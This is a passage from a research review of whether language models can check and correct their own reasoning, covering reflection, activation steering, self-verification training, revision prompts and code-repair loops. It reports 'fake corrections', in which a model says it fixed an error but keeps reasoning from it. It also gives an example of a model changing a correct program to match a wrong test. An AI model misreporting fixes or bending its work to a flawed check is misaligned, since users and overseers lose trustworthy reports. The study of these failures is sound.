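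Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *FoE* that continuing to reason after the first solution is often harmful. They compared the first solution in a chain with the later ones on AIME 2025 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. Excluding cases where both were right, Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 went from right to wrong in 15.5% of cases, went from wrong to right in 5.4%, and was wrong both times in 79.1%. About 94% of its wrong first solutions therefore stayed wrong, and this share is above 91% for every model and benchmark in their results.

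This seems to contradict the experiment by Kang and colleagues, in which the same model on the same benchmark lost 5.8 points when it had to stop at its first answer. The results probably differ because Jiang and colleagues compare solutions within a chain, whereas Kang and colleagues compare final answers. A wrong later solution does no harm if the model returns to its first one before answering, so the result from Kang and colleagues is the better guide to whether stopping early helps. Jiang and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 19.0% from a method called RED that discards later solutions, but RED also intervenes to improve the first one, so not all of the gain can be credited to stopping.

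Jiang and colleagues' analysis of individual errors suggests why later solutions are often poor. They group errors into trees, each consisting of one original mistake and the errors that follow from it. Correcting the original mistake greatly slows the growth of its tree, but correcting only a later error leaves the original to produce more. In Qwen3-8B's chains on AIME 2025, first solutions averaged 6.9 trees with 7.1 errors each, and later solutions averaged 8.1 trees with 8.4 errors each.

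Jiang and colleagues also inserted prompts telling the model that an early step was wrong. During the first solution, the model corrected the error in 67.1% of cases. During later solutions, it refused in 31.1% of cases and made what they call a fake correction in 64.2%, rewording the faulty step but still reasoning from the original mistake. So when the model writes that it made an error, that is only weak evidence that it has fixed it.

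### Internal signals that something is wrong

Conversely, a model can correct an error that its chain of thought never mentions. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found this in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They had GPT-5 write an opening for the chain of thought that contained an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, then placed it at the start of the tested model's reasoning and let the model continue to a final answer. In one case, the planted mistake led the reasoning to a result of $20, but the model's final answer was the correct $18.

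On GSM8K problems with a planted error, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 recovered silently in 55–78% of cases, giving the right final answer after wrong reasoning. They corrected the reasoning itself in under 6%. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, corrected its reasoning openly in 42.7% of cases and recovered silently in 20.1%.

A model might recover because it has memorised the answer, or because it ignores its reasoning and solves the problem again. To test these explanations, Phan and colleagues wrote new problems that could not have been in the training data. In another test, they hid the question so that the model had only the corrupted reasoning to work from. Silent recoveries still occurred in both tests, so neither explanation accounts for all of them, though re-solving may account for some.

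They then looked for a trace of the recovery in the model's *activations*, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. For 1,000 GSM8K training questions, they compared a normal run with a run that had a planted error and ended in a silent recovery. Both runs gave the right answer. At each layer ℓ, they averaged the activations over the tokens of the final answer, which gives one vector h per run, and then took the average difference between the two kinds of run:

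$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{q}\left(h_\ell^{\text{planted}}(q) - h_\ell^{\text{normal}}(q)\right)$$

They call this the *critique vector*. To interpret it, they applied the operation the model uses to convert its last layer into scores for possible next tokens. The highest-scoring tokens included "Wait" and "however" for one model and "wrongly" and "Nope" for another.

Finally, they intervened by adding the vector to the activations at one layer while the model was running, or subtracting it:

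$$h_\ell' = h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

On GSM8K problems with planted errors, Qwen3-4B answered correctly 77% of the time without the vector (α = 0), nearly 90% with it added (α = 1) and just over 50% with it subtracted (α = −1). Adding the vector also helped models find the wrong step in other people's solutions, by about 5 points on the ProcessBench benchmark. The vector therefore affects how models handle errors and isn't just a by-product of that process. It can also make a model reject correct solutions.

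The practical benefit is much smaller on problems without planted errors. Phan and colleagues report consistent gains, but their figures are mixed. Adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's score from 57.7% to 62.9% on GSM8K and lowered R1-14B's from 71.3% to 70.3%. Silent recovery from the models' own errors was also rare. R1-8B had the highest rate, correcting about 11% of its naturally occurring wrong conclusions on GSM8K.

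The difference probably comes from what the model has learned. Any of these models can add 3 and 4, so a planted 3 + 4 = 6 conflicts with what it would have written itself. The model's own mistakes more often fit what it has learned. Phan and colleagues similarly suspect that errors on the AIME come from missing knowledge rather than failed checks. Experiments with planted errors therefore probably overstate how well a model can check its own work.

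### Training a model to check itself

Early attempts to remedy this by training models on examples of correction taught them not to correct at all. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had models attempt each problem twice, with a prompt in between to fix any error. Before fine-tuning, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 52.6% on MATH on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second. After fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones, plus some pairs in which both were right, it stopped changing its answers for better or worse.

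Ordinary reinforcement learning led to much the same behaviour. If the reward depends on whether the final answer is right, a model can do equally well in training by correcting itself or by improving its first answer and repeating it, and the second strategy is easier to learn. That may also be why reinforcement learning improved first answers much more than reflection in Kang and colleagues' comparison.

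The method that Kumar and colleagues developed, SCoRe, makes the second strategy less attractive. In its first stage, it rewards correct second attempts while holding first attempts close to what the original model would have written. In the second stage, it rewards both attempts and adds a bonus

$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two attempts, each 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A recovery earns the bonus, a harmful flip incurs an equal penalty, and repeating an answer gets nothing extra. After this training, accuracy on MATH rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. The recovery rate had gone from about 10% to 14.5% and the harm rate from 30% to about 2%, so most of the improvement came from no longer spoiling right answers.

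Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S²R*, trained models to alternate between solving and verifying within one response until a verification passes. They noticed that models asked to verify an answer usually solve the problem again and compare results, which is likely to repeat the original mistake, so they also collected examples of verification without re-solving. After training on 3,100 initial examples and then reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 81.6% on MATH500. But the same model reached 80.2% after training on an equivalent amount of ordinary long reasoning from a stronger model, so little of the gain can be attributed to verification.

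In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two skills more sharply by training one copy of a model only to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge solutions. For the second copy, the model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a program marked them by comparing their answers with the known one. This copy was rewarded only for correct verdicts, and its training batches contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so it couldn't score well by always giving the same verdict.

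The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen2.5. Solving accuracy is the average over six benchmarks, and verdict accuracy is the share of correct judgements on another model's solutions.

| Model size | Solving accuracy, trained to solve | Solving accuracy, trained to verify | Verdict accuracy, untrained | Verdict accuracy, trained to solve | Verdict accuracy, trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
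| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training models to verify improved their solving about as much as training them to solve did. It also shortened their reasoning, and the 7B model trained to verify used about a quarter as many tokens as the one trained to solve. Training to solve barely changed the 1.5B model's verdict accuracy and lowered the 3B model's, but it raised the 7B model's by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from training to verify. The asymmetry that Chen, Wang and colleagues emphasise may therefore shrink as models grow. They tested only mathematics and no model larger than 7B.

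It isn't surprising that practice in judging helps with solving, since a model often has to work through a problem to judge an answer to it. But the model trained to verify was also better at continuing from reasoning into which the researchers had inserted mistakes, so it had learned something about handling errors as well. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best results at 1.5B and 7B, with average solving accuracies of 22.7% and 40.3%. At 3B it reached 29.4%, about the same as training only to verify. (Methods such as ReVeal also let the model run code during training, which adds external feedback.)

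### When checking provably helps, and what reinforcement learning changes

A self-check doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simplified kind of reasoning in which one wrong step ruins the solution. The model judges each step it proposes and retries any it rejects. With unlimited tries, checking improves accuracy if and only if the false positive rate (the share of wrong steps the model accepts) and the false negative rate (the share of correct steps it rejects) add up to less than 1.

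The condition is T > F, where T and F are the true and false positive rates used earlier, so the model must be more likely to accept a correct step than a wrong one. As with whole solutions, acceptance multiplies the odds that a step is correct by T/F, which raises them exactly when T > F. The chance that all n steps are correct is the chance that one accepted step is correct, raised to the power n, so small improvements at each step compound. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, each right 95% of the time. Without checks, the model succeeds 36% of the time. With a check that accepts 90% of correct steps and half of wrong ones, it succeeds 56% of the time and proposes only about 23 steps in total instead of 20.

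This result assumes that the model is as likely to get a step right after a rejected try as it was before. In practice, a rejection often means that the model doesn't know how to take the step, so the next try will probably fail too. Yu and colleagues show that the condition becomes stricter in that case. Checking is therefore least sure to help where the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

To test the theory, they trained very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. The tasks were multiplication and Sudoku, where a program can judge every step exactly. Checking usually improved accuracy on the harder problems, but not for the smallest model on Sudoku. On multiplication, it also did little for the smallest model when that model wrongly rejected many correct steps. Learning to judge multiplication steps made the two smaller models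 better at solving problems even with checking switched off, which agrees with what Chen, Wang and colleagues found in much larger models.

Yu and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Accuracy rose on hard problems of the kind the models had trained on, but their checks did not become more accurate overall. In multiplication, the models rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones, which Yu and colleagues call an optimistic bias. Each training attempt has a limited number of steps, and a model that keeps rejecting correct work runs out before it reaches an answer. Accepting steps more readily avoids this and takes only a small change to the network's output layer, while learning to tell right steps from wrong ones is harder.

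Checking can also become more frequent at the same time. When the models could skip the check, reinforcement learning made the 4-million-parameter model check much more often, especially on hard multiplications, but only if its sampling during training was more random than usual. With less random sampling, checking stayed rare, probably because a check helps only if the model then tries something different, which more random sampling makes more likely. The reward therefore encouraged frequent checks wherever they helped the model reach right answers on the training problems, whether or not its verdicts became more reliable.

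These networks don't use natural language, so the result may not hold for large models. But it fits what Kang and colleagues found in large models, where reinforcement learning left the gain from reflection almost unchanged. Yu and colleagues also tested their multiplication models on unfamiliar problems. The models had trained on numbers of up to eight digits, and reinforcement learning made only a marginal difference on numbers of nine and ten digits.

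## Asking a model to judge or revise a finished answer

A user who doubts an answer can ask the model to revise it or judge whether it is right. Neither request adds information, so any gain must come from the model detecting something it missed the first time.

### The 2023 experiments

Early methods for self-correction reported large gains. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* criticized some of these experiments for using the correct answers to decide when to stop. After each attempt, a program compared the model's answer with the known one and asked for a revision only if they differed. Right answers were never revised, so the harm rate was zero by design and accuracy could not fall. Under this rule, even random guessing without repeats would reach 100% accuracy on five-option questions within five tries.

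With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, two rounds of revision lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy to 74.7% and GPT-4's from 95.5% to 89.0%. The worst result was on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, where GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The prompt asked the model to find problems with its answer, which may have led it to assume there were some.

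Those models are long obsolete, but the objection about correct answers still applies to any test of self-correction. The 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no consensus on when models can correct their own mistakes. Later experiments cover far more models and tasks, and several count the wrong answers a model fixes separately from the right answers it spoils, which helps explain why the results disagree.

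### Judging its own solutions and other models'

Lu and colleagues ran the widest comparison of verifiers, testing 37 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks that ranged from Sudoku and the AIME to questions about everyday and scientific facts. Each verifier received a problem and a solver's answer, reasoned in writing, and judged the answer correct or incorrect. They then averaged the results separately for models checking their own answers, answers from other sizes in the same family, and answers from other families.

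Verifier gain was smallest when models judged their own solutions and generally largest when they judged solutions from other model families. More accurate solvers gained no more from self-verification than less accurate ones. They were better judges overall, but they accepted a larger share of the wrong solutions written by themselves or by models in the same family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

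To test whether similarity was responsible, Lu and colleagues represented each solution's content as a vector and measured how closely two models' vectors matched, using 24 pairs of models from the same family and 108 pairs from different families. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often the verifier accepted the solver's mistakes. Verifier gain also fell as similarity rose among pairs from different families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear trend.

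Lu and colleagues describe the correlation between similarity and false acceptance as a bias towards solutions that resemble the verifier's own. Another possible explanation is that similar models lack the same knowledge, in which case the verifier would accept the mistake in any wording. The correlation is consistent with both explanations, and both are reasons to choose a verifier from a different model family.

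A large gap between judging its own reasoning and another model's appears in Halder, Saji and colleagues (2025), in *RiddleBench*, a collection of 1,737 puzzles from mock exams for Indian government jobs. In a typical puzzle, the model has to work out who sits where from a list of clues. They gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B flawed solutions and asked whether the reasoning was sound:

| Who wrote the flawed reasoning | Flagged as flawed | Accepted as sound | No verdict within 8,192 tokens |
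|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B itself | 17.3% | 67.7% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.1% | 45.2% | 10.6% |

Halder and colleagues attribute the gap to self-confirmation bias, but the two rows involve different puzzles. QwQ-32B had failed every puzzle in the first row. The second row contains puzzles that DeepSeek-R1 had failed, and QwQ-32B could presumably solve some of them, making the errors easier to spot. The test also included no sound reasoning, so it can't show how often the model would flag errors where there were none. A cleaner experiment would show the model the same wrong solutions and vary only whether it had written them.

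*Hard2Verify* (2025) had several strong closed models judge their own and one another's solutions to open-ended mathematics problems, step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. Both Gemini and GPT-5 caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in Gemini's solutions than in any other model's, so bias alone cannot explain why Gemini missed its own errors. Those errors must be harder to catch. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three verifiers, failed to identify errors in the stronger models' solutions. A verifier from another family therefore helps only if it is also good enough to follow the work.

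### Why strong reasoning models gain less

Reasoning training seems to widen the gap between how well models judge their own work and how well they judge other models' work. Lu and colleagues compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions of the same models given further training that included reinforcement learning. In both Qwen families, this training raised solving accuracy but reduced verifier gain when models judged themselves. It also led them to reject fewer of their own correct solutions and accept more of their wrong ones. Verifier gain rose when models judged solutions from other families, especially for Qwen3.

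They suggest that reasoning models do the useful checking before they answer. To test this, they searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "reconsider". The phrases appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The families that checked on their own also gained least from a separate check.

It is plausible that the early checks used up the possible gains, but the search doesn't prove it. The search shows only that checking language was present, and Kang and colleagues found that most checking within a chain of thought just confirms an earlier result. The model families also differ in accuracy, training data and many other ways. If the explanation is right, suppressing the early checks should make the later check more useful, but Lu and colleagues didn't try that. A simpler possibility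 is that the remaining mistakes come from missing knowledge, which a second reading won't supply.

In Li's experiment on grade-school problems, described earlier, DeepSeek-Chat was by far the most accurate of the three models but corrected the smallest share of its errors, 17% compared with 27% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for Claude 3 Haiku. Li calls this the accuracy–correction paradox and proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker models often make arithmetic mistakes. In Li's data, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation errors, compared with 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's.

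The evidence for this is weak. With only 30 errors from DeepSeek-Chat, the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models. Each model also classified its own errors, although Haiku had failed to recognise most of them. But the pattern is unsurprising, because a strong model's errors come mostly from problems that are hard for it and so differ in difficulty from a weaker model's errors. Testing whether strong models are worse at correction would require comparing models on the same problems.

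Li also allowed up to three rounds of checking and re-solving, starting only from wrong answers. An error counted as corrected if any round produced the right answer. By this measure, GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors, Haiku 61% and DeepSeek-Chat 20%. The weaker models could therefore often find the right answer with more tries, as in pass@k, but the experiment didn't test whether a user who revised every answer would end up with more right ones.

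### Newer models, with and without long reasoning

Most of this evidence comes from open models that are small or old. A few tests from November 2026 use recent models, and revision works better in them than the 2023 results suggest. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026), four models attempted 170 mathematics problems and then revised their answers by several methods, including Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its answer and rewrites it.

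| Model | Initial accuracy | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 38.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.5% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23.5% | 30.6% |

Self-Refine raised the average from 42.2% to 50.3%. Three other methods raised it by about 4 points each, and a fourth lowered it by 2.6, mainly because the Qwen model's score fell by 11.8 points. With 170 problems, the gain for GPT-5.6 Luna is 12 more right answers. All four models made many errors in their first answers, so the result is weak evidence about revision when the first answer is usually right.

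The gain from revising an answer depends heavily on how much the model reasoned before giving it. *BiVerify* (2026) tested a revision method of the same name on DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini models, in some cases with the long reasoning mode both on and off. With this mode on, models started with higher accuracy and had less to gain. The largest gain was 63.3 points on AIME 2025, by GPT-5.4-Mini in its standard mode. A gain that large probably comes from the model doing reasoning it skipped the first time, rather than from fixing slips in otherwise sound work. If so, much of the apparent benefit of self-correction could come from extra computation, which a reasoning model does before it answers.

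Extra rounds of revision don't reliably help reasoning models either. *RefineBench* (2025) contains 1,000 problems from 11 fields, each with a checklist of what a good answer must contain. Most models gained little from five turns of revision when they couldn't see the checklist. Reasoning models kept improving the aspects they had already dealt with, and models in general had trouble identifying what they had missed. Rereading an open-ended answer sentence by sentence won't reveal an omission, since every sentence can be correct even when the answer is incomplete.

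How the model checks its answer also makes some difference. Samanta and colleagues compared ordinary self-criticism with a procedure in which the model writes questions about individual facts or calculations, then answers each one separately. The model can answer them without seeing its solution, so an earlier mistake has less influence. Self-correction produced a larger gain with this procedure than with ordinary self-criticism in six of eight models. Larger models weren't consistently better at verifying their own work.

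### What revision does to right and wrong answers

The average effect of revision doesn't show the balance between recoveries (wrong answers corrected) and harmful flips (right answers made wrong), which varies widely. Zhang measured both for 29 open models on GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

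These counts make revision look somewhat worse than it was. On BoolQ, 12 of the 20 losses were smaller than one percentage point. At the other extreme, Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions. Zhang counts an answer in the wrong format as incorrect, so formatting may explain much of that drop.

Four of Zhang's cases show how the starting accuracy affects the result:

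| Model and task | Initial accuracy | Recoveries | Harmful flips | Revised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 381 | 44 | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 130 | 44 | 86.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 122 | 159 | 88.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27 | 31 | 92.2% |

Revision raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 25.5 points, although it spoiled 19.1% of the model's right answers. There was a net gain because the model started with only 230 right answers and 1,089 wrong ones. That starting accuracy is oddly low. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, measured the same model at 81.6% on a sample of GSM8K, so the way Zhang obtained the first answers probably lowered its score. If the model had started at 81.6%, the same recovery and harm rates would have lowered its accuracy by about 9 points. The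 25.5-point gain therefore doesn't show what revision would do for this model in ordinary use.

The results for reasoning models also need caution, because Phi-4-reasoning-plus had at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning before it had to answer. It reached this limit on 650 of the 1,319 first attempts and 546 of the revisions, so the test often compares unfinished chains of thought. If other reasoning models faced similar limits, their gains may come partly from having a second allowance of tokens. Zhang's tests also include none of the leading closed models.

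The wording of the revision prompt also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five revision prompts for the same initial BoolQ answers, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to change it. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, and prompts that pushed for a change added more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

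Zhang trained small classifiers to predict whether revision would help or hurt on a given question, using features of the first answer such as the probabilities the model had given its tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when every answer was revised, and 86.0% when only the answers selected by the classifier were revised. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, the classifier blocked revisions that would have raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm, for every setting, that the classifier was tested on examples outside its training data.

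Tie and colleagues report apparently much better rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a method in which the model writes and answers questions about its own solution. They tested the method on GPQA, AQUA (multiple-choice mathematics problems) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts), and they conclude that it corrects many wrong answers and spoils few right ones. The last column below shows the result of applying the earlier break-even identity to their figures.

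| Benchmark | Initial accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Implied change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | +18.8 points |
| AQUA | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | +0.2 points |
| HotpotQA | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | +0.2 points |

The recovery rate was highest on HotpotQA, but accuracy there barely rose, because there were seven or eight right answers for every wrong one. The gain on GPQA comes largely from low initial accuracy, which averaged 18.6% across all the models. That figure is suspicious because guessing among the four options would give 25%. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting answers that were wrong for reasons other than poor reasoning. Methods differed widely across the benchmark. One lowered average accuracy on GSM8K by 18.8 points when it had no access to external tools.

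### Tasks with answers that are easier to check

Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. Filling in a Sudoku can take a long search, but checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. But to check its answer to a factual question, such as the date of an event, a model has to know the answer, and if it did, it would probably have answered correctly in the first place.

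Lu and colleagues found that verifiers produced larger gains on Sudoku, mathematics problems and 3SAT, a logic puzzle, than on tests of factual knowledge. Gains were smaller on matrix multiplication, perhaps because verifiers could do little except redo the calculation. But even on the tasks that were easy to check, models gained little from judging their own solutions.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, report a far better result for revision. One of their tasks was SAT, a more general form of 3SAT, in which the model must set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that all of the formula's many short conditions hold. The model can check an answer one condition at a time, and a failed condition indicates which variables to reconsider. They compared SAT with expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam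 (HLE). The table shows accuracy before and after one revision, and the share of initially right answers that the revision spoiled, calculated from their counts.

| Model | SAT accuracy | Right SAT answers spoiled | HLE accuracy | Right HLE answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 77% |
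| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 1% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 1% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 0% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 27% |

(The Gemini Pro row uses Gemini 3 Pro Preview for SAT and Gemini 2.5 Pro for HLE.)

On SAT, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average and spoiled almost no right answers. On HLE, four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones. Overall accuracy still rose a little because there were so many wrong answers to replace, but this looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes. Many of the original right answers may also have been lucky guesses. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model on HLE, revision corrected wrong answers on 10.6% of the questions and spoiled right ones on 9.3%.

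A third benchmark, BBEH, covers varied reasoning tasks. Stav and colleagues had two other language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate how easily a solver could check its answers to each task. Revision tended to help more on tasks rated easier to check, with a rank correlation of 0.65. It helped little or did harm on tasks that scored low on both ease of checking and amount of reasoning needed, such as recommending a film.

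When a task has no clear standard of correctness, a model may treat a request to revise its answer as a request for a different one. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved at least slightly on the same game.

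These results show that revision can help without external feedback, but they don't show that checking is the best use of the extra computation. Stav and colleagues compare the revised answer with a single first answer. The second pass gives the model more computation as well as a chance to check, so either could contribute to the improvement. The better evidence that models were checking is that they rarely changed right answers to wrong ones on SAT. Solving each formula again from scratch would have lost more of the right answers, at least for the weaker models.

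### Training on solutions that the model has accepted

A verifier can also be used to choose training data, rather than to decide which answers reach a user. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, had a model solve questions that came without answers, filter its own solutions, and train on those that passed. The model had no help from a stronger model or from tools. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and code.

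For each question, the model sampled eight solutions and filtered them with three checks. First, it tried to infer the question from the solution alone and compared the result with the real question, which can show that the solution answers a different question. It then checked the facts and logic, and finally judged whether the answer was correct. Each check ran five times, and one negative verdict was enough to reject a solution.

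Repeating a weak check can in principle make it very selective. Suppose one verdict accepts 95% of correct solutions and 70% of wrong ones. If 15 verdicts were independent, requiring all of them to be positive would keep 46% of correct solutions but only 0.5% of wrong ones. The real improvement is much smaller because the same model will often repeat a misjudgement. Losing half of the correct solutions would be a problem for a user who needs an answer to one question, but it does little harm when building a training set, because questions can be left out as long as enough others remain.

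The table gives the average gain in percentage points over two test benchmarks in each field. (The abstract's larger figures, such as 16.7 points for mathematics, add the two gains together.)

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +3.2 | +4.4 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.6 | +2.7 | +5.0 |

When Lee and Liang replaced the filter's three checks with a plain question about correctness, also repeated five times, the 4B model's gain in mathematics fell from 8.4 to 4.9 points. The gains are modest in absolute terms, since 10 points on the 30-problem AIME 2026 is three more problems solved. The method also still depends partly on known answers, because Lee and Liang used benchmarks with answers to choose which version of the trained model to keep.

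Lee and Liang also tried the same filter at the time of answering, without any training. This raised Qwen3-4B from 59.3% to 68.0% on AIME 2026, slightly below the 69.3% reached with training, but needed up to 168 calls to the model for each problem instead of one. The gain seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that Qwen3 models benefit very little from judging their own solutions. The results probably differ because the experiments allowed different amounts of checking. Lu and colleagues used a single verdict of at most 8,192 tokens, while Lee and Liang used up to 20 calls per solution with four times that limit. Some of the gain may also come from sampling eight solutions, but the comparison doesn't include a simple majority vote among them to test this.

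The clearest evidence that the filter helped comes from code. Qwen3-4B did worse than before on both test benchmarks after training on all its programs, but better than before on both after training only on the programs that passed the filter. The model had judged the programs by reading them, without running any.

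## Checking code by running it

Most coding agents now use external feedback in a loop. The model writes or changes some code, runs it, reads the output or error message, and then either revises the code or stops.

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023) described an early version of this loop. Its prompts gave the model error messages, the results of unit tests or the model's own explanation of its code. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), Olausson and colleagues were more sceptical. According to Arimbur's summary in *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), they found that GPT-4 benefited substantially, but weaker models such as GPT-3.5 often failed to improve or got worse.

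Arimbur repeated the test with seven newer models, the smallest with 8 billion parameters. Each had up to five attempts at every problem in HumanEval and in a 257-problem version of MBPP. After a failure, the model received the problem, its last program and the error message. All seven models improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP.

This is close to the best case for the loop, because the feedback came from the same tests that decided the score. The model stopped as soon as its program passed, so it could never break a correct one. The early self-correction experiments that used the known answers to decide when to stop had the same advantage. An agent working on a real project doesn't have the scoring tests, so it must rely on existing tests or write its own. Some of the repairs also had little to do with programming. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained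 the most on HumanEval, but it started low partly because its reasoning text sometimes prevented Arimbur's software from extracting the code.

### What running the code can't settle

Running a program is enough to reveal some failures, such as syntax errors. To detect the rest, someone has to know what the program should have done.

Suppose a shop takes 10% off orders of more than 100 euros, and the model misreads this as 100 euros or more:

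```python
def price(total):
    return total * 0.9 if total >= 100 else total

def test_price():
    assert price(50) == 50
    assert price(100) == 90
    assert price(200) == 180
```

All three assertions pass, but the second is wrong because an order of exactly 100 euros should cost 100 euros. The model put the same misreading into both the program and the test. Further tests based on that misreading would pass too.

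A wrong test can also lead a model to break a correct program. If the model had written `total > 100` and then the same test, the second assertion would have failed, and the model might well have changed the program to match the test. That would be a harmful flip even though the interpreter's output was accurate.

A test can also be correct but miss the case that matters. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bug that occurs only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this condition may change how the function handles non-empty lists, test it on a non-empty list, and conclude that it has fixed the bug.

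### Do agents that write tests solve more problems?

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Six models each attempted its 500 issues, using a simple agent program that gave them only a command line. The standard prompt recommended testing edge cases but left it to the model whether and how to test. (The issues and their fixes are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.)

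| Model | Runs in which it wrote a new test file | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file, yet it solved nearly as many issues as the best model. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show whether tests help. Comparing solved and unsolved issues for the same model can't show this either, because difficult issues may prompt more testing. In runs with new test files, agents ran those files an average of 6.45 times on issues they failed to solve and 4.82 times on issues they solved.

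The better evidence comes from changing the prompt. Chen, Peng and colleagues asked two models to write at least one new test file per issue and told two others not to write any:

| Model | Change to the prompt | Issues solved before | Issues solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 |
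| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 began writing tests on 93.2% of the issues, but its total stayed the same because it solved 27 new issues and failed 27 it had solved before. Some of those changes would probably have occurred without a new prompt, since each model ran only once per issue under each prompt.

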